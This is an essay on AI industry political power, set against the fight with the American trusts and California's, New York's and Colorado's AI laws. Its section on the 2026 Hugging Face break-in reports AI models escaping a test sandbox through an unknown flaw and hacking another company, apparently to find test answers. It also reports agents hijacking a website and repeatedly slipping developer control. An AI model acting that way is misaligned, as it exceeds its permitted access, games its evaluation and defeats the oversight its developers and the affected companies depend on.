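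The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a single platform that passes users' requests to many models, so it excludes everyone who goes directly to a developer. Chinese models with downloadable weights accounted for about 66 percent of activity there in July 2026, but they are very unlikely to receive that share of what American companies and consumers spend on AI, so a measure based on revenue might look quite different.

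A company's size or local importance can give it political influence even if it doesn't dominate its market. Zingales notes that the main employer in a town has political influence even if it sells its products in a competitive market elsewhere. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars can afford lobbyists and lawyers whether or not it has strong rivals. Competition between developers also doesn't reduce their shared interest in avoiding a rule that would burden all of them.

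The circularity problem poorly describes the most concentrated parts of the supply chain, because power there does not depend on winning over American legislators. TSMC and ASML are foreign companies, and China dominates gallium production. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu concludes that competition law cannot reach these bottlenecks, which leaves governments to contest them with export controls and industrial policy.

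AI developers may gain more political influence from their expertise than from their market share. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. AI companies know far more about their systems than a regulator does, and officials who meet repeatedly with the same experts find it hard not to defer to them. Ball opposes a central AI regulator partly for this reason. He argues from general theory and offers no data on AI companies, but the mechanism is plausible. It would also leave almost no trace in records of lobbying or donations.

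Ball expects AI developers to be only one of the groups lobbying regulators. Doctors, lawyers, teachers, banks and media companies all stand to lose business to AI, and he expects them to press for rules that slow it down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check a model's work. He sees this as a danger, but it could help with the circularity problem, because these groups are rich, well organised and used to winning, and have their own reasons to oppose the AI companies.

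He adds that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. Even if he is right, this is only partly reassuring, because a company that profits from the way AI is developing now does not need a new law to protect it and may be content if legislators pass nothing.

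## The American trusts, 1890 to 1914

Reformers who want to change the course of AI often cite the United States between 1890 and 1914. Acemoglu and Johnson, in *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, want to revive methods they believe worked for the Progressives, a loose alliance of politicians, journalists and campaigners who tried to limit the power of big business. Zingales also thinks the country first brought that power under control in these years. The Progressives' main opponents were the trusts. A trust was originally a legal device that put several companies under one board, but the word came to mean any giant firm. The trusts had money, allies in Congress and a method of choosing senators that suited them. If reformers beat them without a war or a depression, that would be evidence against the claim that correction needs an outside shock.

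### What the trusts controlled

In the 1870s, Standard Oil's share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent. *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019) attributes this rise more to railway discounts than to efficient refineries. The railways had planned to divide the oil traffic among themselves with the help of a few chosen refiners, who would get a discount on their own shipments and a payment on their competitors' shipments. Oil producers fought the plan, sometimes violently, and it never took effect. But for several months refiners outside the scheme expected ruin, and John D. Rockefeller, Standard's president, used that time to buy out his rivals in Cleveland. Standard was then large enough to demand discounts from the railways, which helped it buy most of the remaining refiners.

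The price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10 during the decade, so consumers had little to complain about. The anger came from oil producers, rival refiners, and people who feared what so much money would do to politics.

Firms in other industries soon combined too. Between 1896 and 1904, about 1,800 firms merged into nearly 160 combinations, and roughly a third of the combinations started with more than 70 percent of their markets. U.S. Steel, formed in 1901, started with 61.6 percent of the country's steel output, according to historian Gabriel Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism*.

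State legislatures chose US senators at the time, so a company that wanted an ally in the Senate had to win over legislators rather than voters. The U.S. Senate's *Treason of the Senate* recounts that businesses with a stake in federal policy offered those legislators money. Zingales quotes Collis Huntington, a California railway magnate who thought it a man's duty to "go up and bribe" a politician who would not otherwise do right. In Ohio, Standard Oil was accused of bribing legislators to make its treasurer's father a senator, though an investigation reached no firm conclusion.

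Two mine owners competing for the same Montana Senate seat in 1899 reportedly spent more than $1 million between them, or $27.8 million in 2012 prices. Schiller and Stewart (2013), in *The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment*, calculate that this was nearly $5.9 million more than the main candidates spent on Montana's 2012 Senate race. But the mine owners were spending against each other, which is different from an industry buying a seat.

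Presidential campaigns also relied on company money. In 1896 Standard gave $250,000 to a fund that Marcus Hanna, a Republican party boss from Ohio, was raising to defeat William Jennings Bryan, the Democratic candidate. Lamoreaux counts the gift as an example of Standard using its wealth for political ends. Sitkoff (2003), in *Politics and the Business Corporation*, describes the same payment as more like a tax. Hanna's party assessed banks at a quarter of one percent of their capital, and by 1900 he was returning contributions above or below the sum he had set. Both accounts may be right, because a company could want Bryan to lose and also be afraid to refuse Hanna. Acemoglu and Robinson's model includes an elite that buys power, but not a politician who demands money from it.

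### A law with almost nobody to enforce it

The states acted before Congress did. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, discovered that the Standard Oil Company had joined a trust in breach of its Ohio charter, and he sued to dissolve it. Hanna warned him in writing that the case was "a great mistake" for a man in line for promotion. Watson carried on and won in 1892. Standard left the trust but kept its monopoly by moving its legal home to New Jersey, where a new law allowed one company to own others. More than a dozen states had passed antitrust laws by 1890, but companies could easily escape them by incorporating in a single permissive state.

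In 1890 Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise. Both parties had promised action against monopoly in their 1888 platforms. Gordon, in *Sherman Antitrust Act 26 Stat. 209 (1890)*, finds the framers' intentions unclear, but points to the failure of state laws and a long-standing hostility to monopoly, sharpened by an economic depression. At first the Act did the trusts very little harm, which may be the simplest reason they did not stop it.

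Letwin's *The First Decade of the Sherman Act* shows how few resources the government had to enforce the act. The Department of Justice employed 18 lawyers in 1890, and a group of ten was already responsible for 13,000 claims against the government. Congress provided no extra money for antitrust cases, and the department had almost no investigators. As late as 1903, it told a father whose daughter had been kidnapped to find the names of the kidnappers and witnesses himself. The government's local prosecutors earned most of their income from a fee for each case, so they tended to avoid difficult ones. The first federal antitrust case was against coal dealers in Nashville. The attorney general also passed on a complaint about a "wheat trust" supposedly sponsored by a farmers' organisation.

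Letwin thinks critics have been too quick to accuse the early attorneys general of bad faith. His evidence supports him, since the Justice Department could barely afford stationery and was not underfunding antitrust work in particular. But the trusts did not need to sabotage enforcement, because Congress would not pay for it.

The courts were another obstacle, because federal judges worried that if Washington regulated a corporation chartered by a state, the states would lose their own authority over it. The largest wave of mergers came after the Sherman Act of 1890, and by 1904 the United States had far more trusts than when the Act passed. Some scholars blame the Act, because a price-fixing agreement between separate firms was easier to prosecute than a merger. Smythe, writing in the UC Davis Law Review, instead sees the mergers and the early court decisions as responses to the same economic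 upheaval.

### Scandal and the Tillman Act

The next reform began with the presidential election of 1904. Theodore Roosevelt's campaign raised money from large corporations, and the chairman of the Republican committee had previously run the department that investigated them. Nobody proved any wrongdoing, but it looked improper, and the following year Roosevelt asked Congress to ban all political contributions by corporations. Corrado's *Money and Politics* describes how a citizens' group, the National Publicity Law Organization, lobbied for regulation and disclosure. Partly to get attention, Benjamin Tillman, a Democratic senator from South Carolina, took up a bill that had made no progress in 1901. The Tillman Act of 1907 barred corporations from contributing to federal campaigns.

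Sitkoff argues that companies, despite their skill at lobbying, let the ban on corporate campaign contributions pass because many of them welcomed it. Each company paid because its competitors were paying, and fundraisers exploited this by telling companies what their rivals had pledged. No company could safely stop alone, but the ban let them all stop at once. The *New York Times* ran an editorial headed "Happy Corporations", in which a leading financier compared the law to a serf's liberation from a tyrant.

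This is the kind of reform that Posner and Vermeule consider most coherent, because it served the interests of the people who might have blocked it. But Sitkoff's direct evidence that the companies were happy is mostly a few remarks in the press, and an executive whose donations have become a scandal has good reason to call them extortion.

The Tillman Act was also easy to evade. A company could raise its managers' pay and let them make the donation. Congress knew about such gaps and rejected stricter proposals. Roosevelt's plan would still have let company owners donate from their personal wealth, and the Center for Public Integrity judges that the Act was unenforceable. Congress added disclosure rules in 1910 and 1911. Companies that expected to evade the ban had little reason to fight it, so the Act is poor evidence that reformers overpowered them.

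### Standard Oil in court

The Standard Oil case is much better evidence. The journalist Ida Tarbell published a history of the company's methods in 1904, and a federal investigation found that Standard was still receiving what amounted to secret railway discounts long after Congress had tried to outlaw them in 1887. Congress then closed the loophole. Presidents Roosevelt and Taft brought more Sherman Act cases than their predecessors, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil and American Tobacco.

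The Court resolved the old worry about state charters with what became known as the Rule of Reason. A price-fixing agreement between firms was always illegal, but a single large corporation broke the law only if it had set out to exclude others from the trade. No state could authorise a corporation to do that, so a federal case did not intrude on the states' powers. Chief Justice Edward White found the evidence of Standard Oil's intent overwhelming.

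Standard Oil could not rely on other businesses to defend it. Independent producers and refiners had been fighting it for decades out of self-interest, and Pennsylvania's oil producers had tried to form their own monopoly and raise prices. Roosevelt divided the trusts into good and bad ones and reached informal understandings with some of them, so a company on good terms with the White House probably saw little to gain from defending the most hated firm in the country. Judges with life tenure also made the final decision, and a threat like Hanna's would have meant nothing to them.

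Whether the judgment reduced Standard's power is harder to say, because the company was already losing ground. Kolko gives these market shares for Standard and for U.S. Steel, which the courts never broke up:

| Firm | Early share | Around 1911 | 1920s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil (refining) | 90% (1899) | 80% (1911) | 45% (1926) |
| U.S. Steel (ingots and castings) | 62.9% (1901–05) | 52.5% (1911–15) | 46.2% (1921–25) |

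Both firms lost about ten percentage points in the first period. Afterwards the former Standard companies together lost another 35, while U.S. Steel lost about six. The Court's decision may not explain the whole difference, because oil was changing faster than steel. Lamp oil and similar products fell from 63 percent of the industry's output in 1899 to 15 percent in 1919, as electricity replaced lamps and cars created a demand for petrol. New fields in Texas and California made fortunes for Standard's rivals. Kolko thinks that the break-up sped up a decline that had already begun and made the surviving companies less lethargic. Those companies did not compete with one another at first. The case proves that a court could defeat the most powerful company in America, but it is less clear how much the defeat changed the oil market.

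### Changing who chose the Senate

Direct election of senators was the hardest reform to pass because it needed the approval of senators who owed their seats to the existing system. According to Annenberg Classroom, the Populist Party, which mainly represented indebted farmers, was the first party to endorse it, in 1896. Congress rejected or ignored hundreds of resolutions proposing the change.

States worked around the Senate with the "Oregon system", in which voters chose a Senate candidate in a primary and candidates for the state legislature pledged to honour the result. More than half the states adopted it, according to the National Archives. A senator who already had to win a popular vote had much less to lose from an amendment requiring one. This is an answer to Posner and Vermeule's question about who would carry out a reform. Reformers used state governments, which the Senate did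 not control, to change some senators' incentives before they needed those senators' votes.

Big companies did not control everything people read. Railway, sugar and steel firms owned shares in publishing businesses, as Nieman Reports notes, but a publisher could still make money by attacking big companies. In 1906, after courts had convicted two senators of taking fees to intercede with federal agencies for business clients, *Cosmopolitan* magazine ran a nine-part series accusing the Senate of treason. The series doubled the magazine's circulation within two months. The magazine's owner, William Randolph Hearst, was an ambitious member of the House, and the articles relied on innuendo and exaggeration, which led Roosevelt to coin the word "muckraker".

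The series was one of several causes of the amendment. Southern senators had blocked direct election for decades because they feared it would give Black voters more influence. By 1906, many southern states had passed Jim Crow laws that drove Black citizens out of the electorate, and the objection lost its force. Another bribery scandal, over the election of Senator William Lorimer of Illinois, helped persuade the Senate to approve the change in 1911, and the states ratified the Seventeenth Amendment in 1913.

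Schiller and Stewart think the Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced the direct election of senators in 1913, failed to deliver what its supporters promised. They estimate that Senate candidates before 1913 spent about $215 million a year in 2012 prices, compared with almost $1.2 billion in the 2012 election cycle. The comparison is shaky because the earlier figure extrapolates from three contests, two of which they picked out as unusually expensive, and because paying to persuade millions of voters is different from bribing a few legislators. They also report that senators' voting records became more moderate after the change, to suit the general electorate. The amendment seems to have changed whom senators had to please without making it cheaper to run.

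### The laws of 1914 and Kolko's objection

In 1914 Congress passed two further laws under President Woodrow Wilson. The Clayton Act listed practices that the Sherman Act had left vague. It restricted price discrimination, share purchases that reduced competition, and seating the same directors on the boards of competing companies. The other law created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could order firms to stop "unfair methods of competition". The Senate approved the final version of the FTC law by 43 votes to 5.

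Such a lopsided vote is suspicious if the law was meant to hurt the country's most powerful companies. Kolko argued in the 1960s that it never was. In his account, the big firms had tried and failed to control their markets through mergers, as their falling market shares show, so they turned to Washington for stability. Federal regulation also protected them from the states, where more radical movements had a better chance of writing the rules. According to Democracy's *What New Left History Gave Us*, Kolko's book completely undermined the accepted view that the government had set out to restrain big business and had succeeded.

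The early history of the FTC fits Kolko's argument well. The US Chamber of Commerce endorsed a commission by a large majority, and a lawyer on the Chamber's trust committee drafted the bill that gave the FTC its main power. Edward Hurley, a manufacturer who became the commission's second chairman, told a business audience in 1916 that he tried "to work wholly in the interest of business". The commission advised companies in advance on whether their plans were legal, although Congress had not given it that job. Unions wanted a clear exemption from the antitrust laws but did not get one.

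But Kolko tends to treat support for a law as control over it. The lawyer from the Chamber, George Rublee, made the FTC bill stronger. Chamber members split 307 to 306 on whether the commission should rule on companies' plans in advance, so business hardly had a single position to impose. Bankers opposed the limits on shared directors and lost. If companies wanted federal rules because they feared harsher ones from the states, then public pressure helped produce the federal rules, and companies were bargaining for the mildest law they could get, which is a weaker kind of power than the one Kolko describes.

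An essay published by Econlib goes further, accusing Kolko of distorting historical evidence, though it grants that he disproved the old picture of high-minded reformers. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* calls his evidence surprisingly weak, although its writers later withdrew their charge that he had doctored a quotation. Even without those charges, his thesis fits the FTC much better than the Standard Oil judgment, which the company fought and lost.

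### How far the case refutes the strong claim

Standard Oil comes close to refuting the strong claim. The company was dominant, it used money and its allies used threats, and it still lost. The depression of the early 1890s was long over by 1911, and the country was at peace. The Republican Party did split in 1912, which helped Wilson win, but Roosevelt and Taft were quarreling partly over how to treat the trusts, so the split hardly counts as an outside shock. However, Standard's enemies included much of its own industry, so the case does not show that reformers could have beaten a united oil business.

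The New Deal restores some support for the strong claim. Zingales holds that business power was tamed more fully in the 1930s, when Congress separated commercial from investment banking and broke up layered corporate empires, and Thurman Arnold, the new head of antitrust at the Justice Department, enforced the law aggressively. These changes followed the Great Depression, the sort of shock the strong claim requires. The victory was also not permanent. Lamoreaux describes how the antitrust officials of the late 1930s began to treat size itself as the offence, and how a backlash among economists and lawyers prevailed in the courts once the economy worsened in the 1970s.

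The milder claim, that concentration makes correction later and weaker, fits this period fairly well. Standard had its monopoly by about 1880, and the Supreme Court broke it up 31 years later. Zingales counts four decades of reform before the country regained a balance between business and the state. Brookings identifies three great merger waves in American history and finds a burst of political activity after each, so concentration seems to provoke a response, but the response may not come in time. The Standard Oil judgment came 21 years after the Sherman Act, which is longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed.

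Several conditions that helped the reformers may not return. The trusts' victims included other businesses, which had money and knew exactly who was hurting them. New oil fields and new uses for oil were weakening Standard during the litigation. States could experiment with laws and ways of holding elections that Congress would not take up. Companies also still needed large numbers of workers, including those who opposed them. The southern senators' change of heart helped too, but nobody should want to repeat it.

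## California's and New York's laws on frontier AI

American states acted on AI before Congress did, as they had against the trusts. California's legislature passed a strict bill on frontier AI in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder one in 2025. In 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, he began to restore some of the first bill's provisions. New York's legislature also passed a strict bill, which the state softened before it took effect.

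### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Few if any models were that large at the time, so in practice the bill would have covered the next generation of models from a handful of companies.

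Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

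The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

In August 2024, ahead of the final votes, Wiener dropped from the bill a proposed state agency for frontier models and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for both changes, and afterwards it told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

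### The campaign and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis for legislators, lists "a host of tech companies" and labour organisations among the supporters, and a coalition of industry associations among the opponents. The industry was divided, but most of its largest companies opposed the bill, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

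*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (Zeff, 2025) describes a fierce campaign in which technology leaders warned that the bill would stifle America's AI boom. Eight members of Congress from California also intervened, an unusual move on a state bill according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The legislature passed the bill anyway. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. An override needed two thirds of each house, six more votes than the bill had received in the Assembly, and the legislature had not overridden a veto since about 1980.

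Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned in his veto message that this "could give the public a false sense of security". He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a company used its model for anything risky. He also wanted rules based on more evidence, and he appointed experts to help write them.

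### What came back in SB 53

The experts reported in June 2025. Under their "trust but verify" approach, companies would design their own safety practices but would have to disclose the evidence, and public bodies would have the means to check it. In July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had rewritten another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

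| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty to take reasonable care | Required; the developer must follow whatever plan it publishes |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban |
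| Shutdown capability | Required | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Incidents that count | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that kill, injure or cause a catastrophe |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
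| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |

Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?* explains that under SB 53, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish its plan, follow that plan, or report an incident. Penalizing companies for not following their own plans gives them a reason to promise less. A developer may also change its plan if it publishes and explains the change, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment in February 2026.

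Some of the differences between the two columns arose only in the last weeks before the final vote. The July version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million. Later amendments cut that to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and excused false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith. They also let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models they use internally, though the emergency office still gets a confidential summary. Another amendment limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm, which became important the following summer.

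In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. His later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), criticises the late changes to the rules for employees who report dangers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Alex Bores, whose later run for Congress attracted heavy spending by the AI industry, sponsored it in the Assembly. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It required them to have a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours, and it banned them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to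 $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended text largely follows California's SB 53. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, drops the ban on risky releases, and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is still somewhat stronger than SB 53 because it keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

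Both states therefore kept the duty to disclose and dropped the rule that would have let a state forbid a release. Lindblom's theory predicts this split, but there are only two cases, and the second is partly a copy of the first.

### Pressure or honest disagreement

The evidence for industry pressure is fairly good. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, even if its headquarters were elsewhere. He was right about the bill's reach, but a governor may care more about jobs and tax revenue than about whether a company can escape a rule. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

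In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom cites the same figure but draws a different lesson from it. He argues that growth and regulation are compatible, because California still has 32 of the top 50 AI companies even though no state has regulated technology more aggressively. If he is right, the warnings about companies leaving deserved less weight than they got in 2024.

But people without an obvious financial interest also objected. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model's danger depends mostly on who uses it and for what, so a developer cannot make the model itself safe against misuse. Newsom similarly complained that SB 1047 ignored how companies used their models. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, worried about the bill's effect on open models, which anyone can download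 and change. The original developer would have stayed responsible for a modified version unless somebody had spent at least $10 million modifying it, so a company could reasonably have decided not to publish its model.

Few prominent critics of the bill appear to have been entirely independent. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued publicly that it would hurt academic research and open models, and Newsom then chose her to help lead his expert group. She had also founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. The members of Congress who intervened came from California, the state with the most to lose if AI companies moved. These interests do not make any of the critics insincere, and Li's company does not affect whether her argument about academic research is sound.

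The objections can explain only some of the cuts. Worries about open models can explain why SB 53 has no shutdown rule and no general liability for what a model does, and doubts about the evidence can explain why it starts with disclosure. Neither explains why the maximum penalty fell by 90% in the last weeks, or why contractors lost their protection. Those changes mostly saved companies money and trouble, and they look like the result of bargaining.

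Newsom's main reason for vetoing SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with the law he later signed. He objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but the later law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. A defender could fairly say that if the threshold turns out to be wrong, a narrow disclosure law does less damage than a narrow liability law. But that argument is about the harm from a badly drawn law, and Newsom put more weight on safety in his veto message.

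The companies may also have accepted SB 53 because it required little that was new. Several already published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI opposed it.

### The break-in that the law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED reports that OpenAI had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine through OpenAI's research network, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

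SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months, and it did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below the law's definition of a catastrophe. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. A lawyer might argue that this exception should not apply because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. But according to Pho, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

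According to Mission Local, the law also did not cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside organisations' systems, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it counted a model's autonomous behaviour as an incident if that behaviour clearly raised the risk of critical harm. The public might have learned of the Hugging Face break-in only a few days sooner, since OpenAI itself announced it on July 21. A report might have made a bigger difference in the German case, which came out through Reuters months later. It is unclear whether yearly audits would have prevented either incident.

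This is awkward for a law meant mainly to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, still defends the approach as a first step and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. It also calls on California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The guide's list of contributors illustrates Zingales's point about jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, is at OpenAI. A third contributor moved into government instead, joining the state emergency office that receives the incident reports.

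### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition statute, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and on public nuisance, the doctrine that Californian cities and counties used against makers of lead paint. Both are much older than SB 53. The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, and its introduction does not mention it.

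Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that they had done so. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. That claim might overlap with SB 53, which penalises a company for breaking its published safety framework, and state lawyers can use the unfair competition statute to enforce other laws. But the older laws offer Bonta more than SB 53, which would allow a fine of up to $1 million per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

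The complaint also shows how little the state knew. OpenAI had recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that "far more is required". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

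Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. In 2025 he cleared its conversion into a more conventional company in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). When he announced the agreement, he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won. A state that bargains for a company to stay shows the dependence that Lindblom described, but Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later.

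Other states, such as Alabama and Iowa, have less of an AI industry to protect than California does. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, as he announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and Iowa's attorney general joined a coalition of states that accused the company of endangering their residents.

### A delayed correction, so far

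The break-in changed what both the governor and OpenAI were asking for. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review AI models for safety risks. He then ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) identifies the kill switch as part of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Both measures are still weaker than their counterparts in that bill. The new law, as Newsom's order describes it, certifies reviewers, while SB 1047 would have made every covered developer hire an auditor. The agencies have so far only been told to draft a shutdown rule.

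Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to cover models that are still in training or testing, as SB 1047 would have done. But the company's proposal is narrow, because it defines a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. Bonta's complaint describes another attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own critical systems. An attack of that kind would not count under OpenAI's definition unless it also exposed somebody else's data.

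The record is best described as a correction that was delayed and somewhat weakened but not blocked, which is what the mildest version of the circularity problem predicts. A law passed in ordinary times, over OpenAI's opposition, and the later push to strengthen it followed a failure of the technology itself, not an outside shock. Ordinary compromise explains much of this record, since Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. But compromise over cost and open models does not explain the late cuts to penalties and whistleblower protection, or a veto whose main reason the governor set aside within a year. The companies lost in both legislatures, which passed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act by large majorities, but did much better with the two governors, where their influence seems to have mattered most.

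## Colorado's AI law and the federal effort to override the states

Colorado passed the country's first broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it in 2026, before it took effect. Over the same period, the federal government repeatedly tried to override, or preempt, state AI laws. Companies that wanted preemption got a lot of help from the White House but almost none from Congress.

### What the 2024 act asked of companies

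California's and New York's laws on frontier AI are mainly about catastrophes and apply to a handful of developers. Colorado's act was about discrimination and applied to almost any organisation that used AI to help decide who got a job, a home, a loan or an insurance policy. The act called these "consequential decisions" and classed an AI system as "high-risk" if it made one or was a substantial factor in making one.

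The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required both the companies that made such systems (developers) and the organisations that used them (deployers) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant AI decisions that put people at a disadvantage because of characteristics such as race or sex. Because "reasonable care" is vague, the act listed tasks for each group. A developer or deployer that completed its list was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state rebutted the presumption.

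If a hospital bought software to rank job applicants, the software's maker would have had to give the hospital the documents it needed to assess the risks, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems, to earn the presumption. It would also have had to warn the attorney general and its known customers within 90 days of learning that the software had probably discriminated. To earn the same presumption, the hospital would have had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and check the software every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the AI, let them correct wrong data, and offer rejected applicants an appeal to a person where technically feasible.

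Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Insurers and banks counted as compliant if they already answered to comparable rules.

### Two years of postponement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts. He soon set up a working group to revise it. In August 2025 he put the act on the agenda of a special legislative session, which drew four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

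Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic Senate majority leader and the act's sponsor, thought he had a compromise that business groups, consumer advocates, unions and educators could accept, but the deal failed. "Big tech didn't like the deal because they don't like the liability," he said, as Denver7 reported. He told the Senate that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 act than accept the compromise, according to the Alamosa Citizen. The legislature instead delayed the act's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

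This account comes from a legislator who had just lost, but it is specific, and it fits Olson's logic. A small group with a lot at stake stopped a deal that a much broader coalition, including other businesses, was ready to sign. Business Law Today argues that the delay was no victory for the technology lobby, because the act had survived, but it lasted less than nine more months.

### A pause without a ruling

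On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six constitutional claims. It argued that the act violated free speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to the act's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

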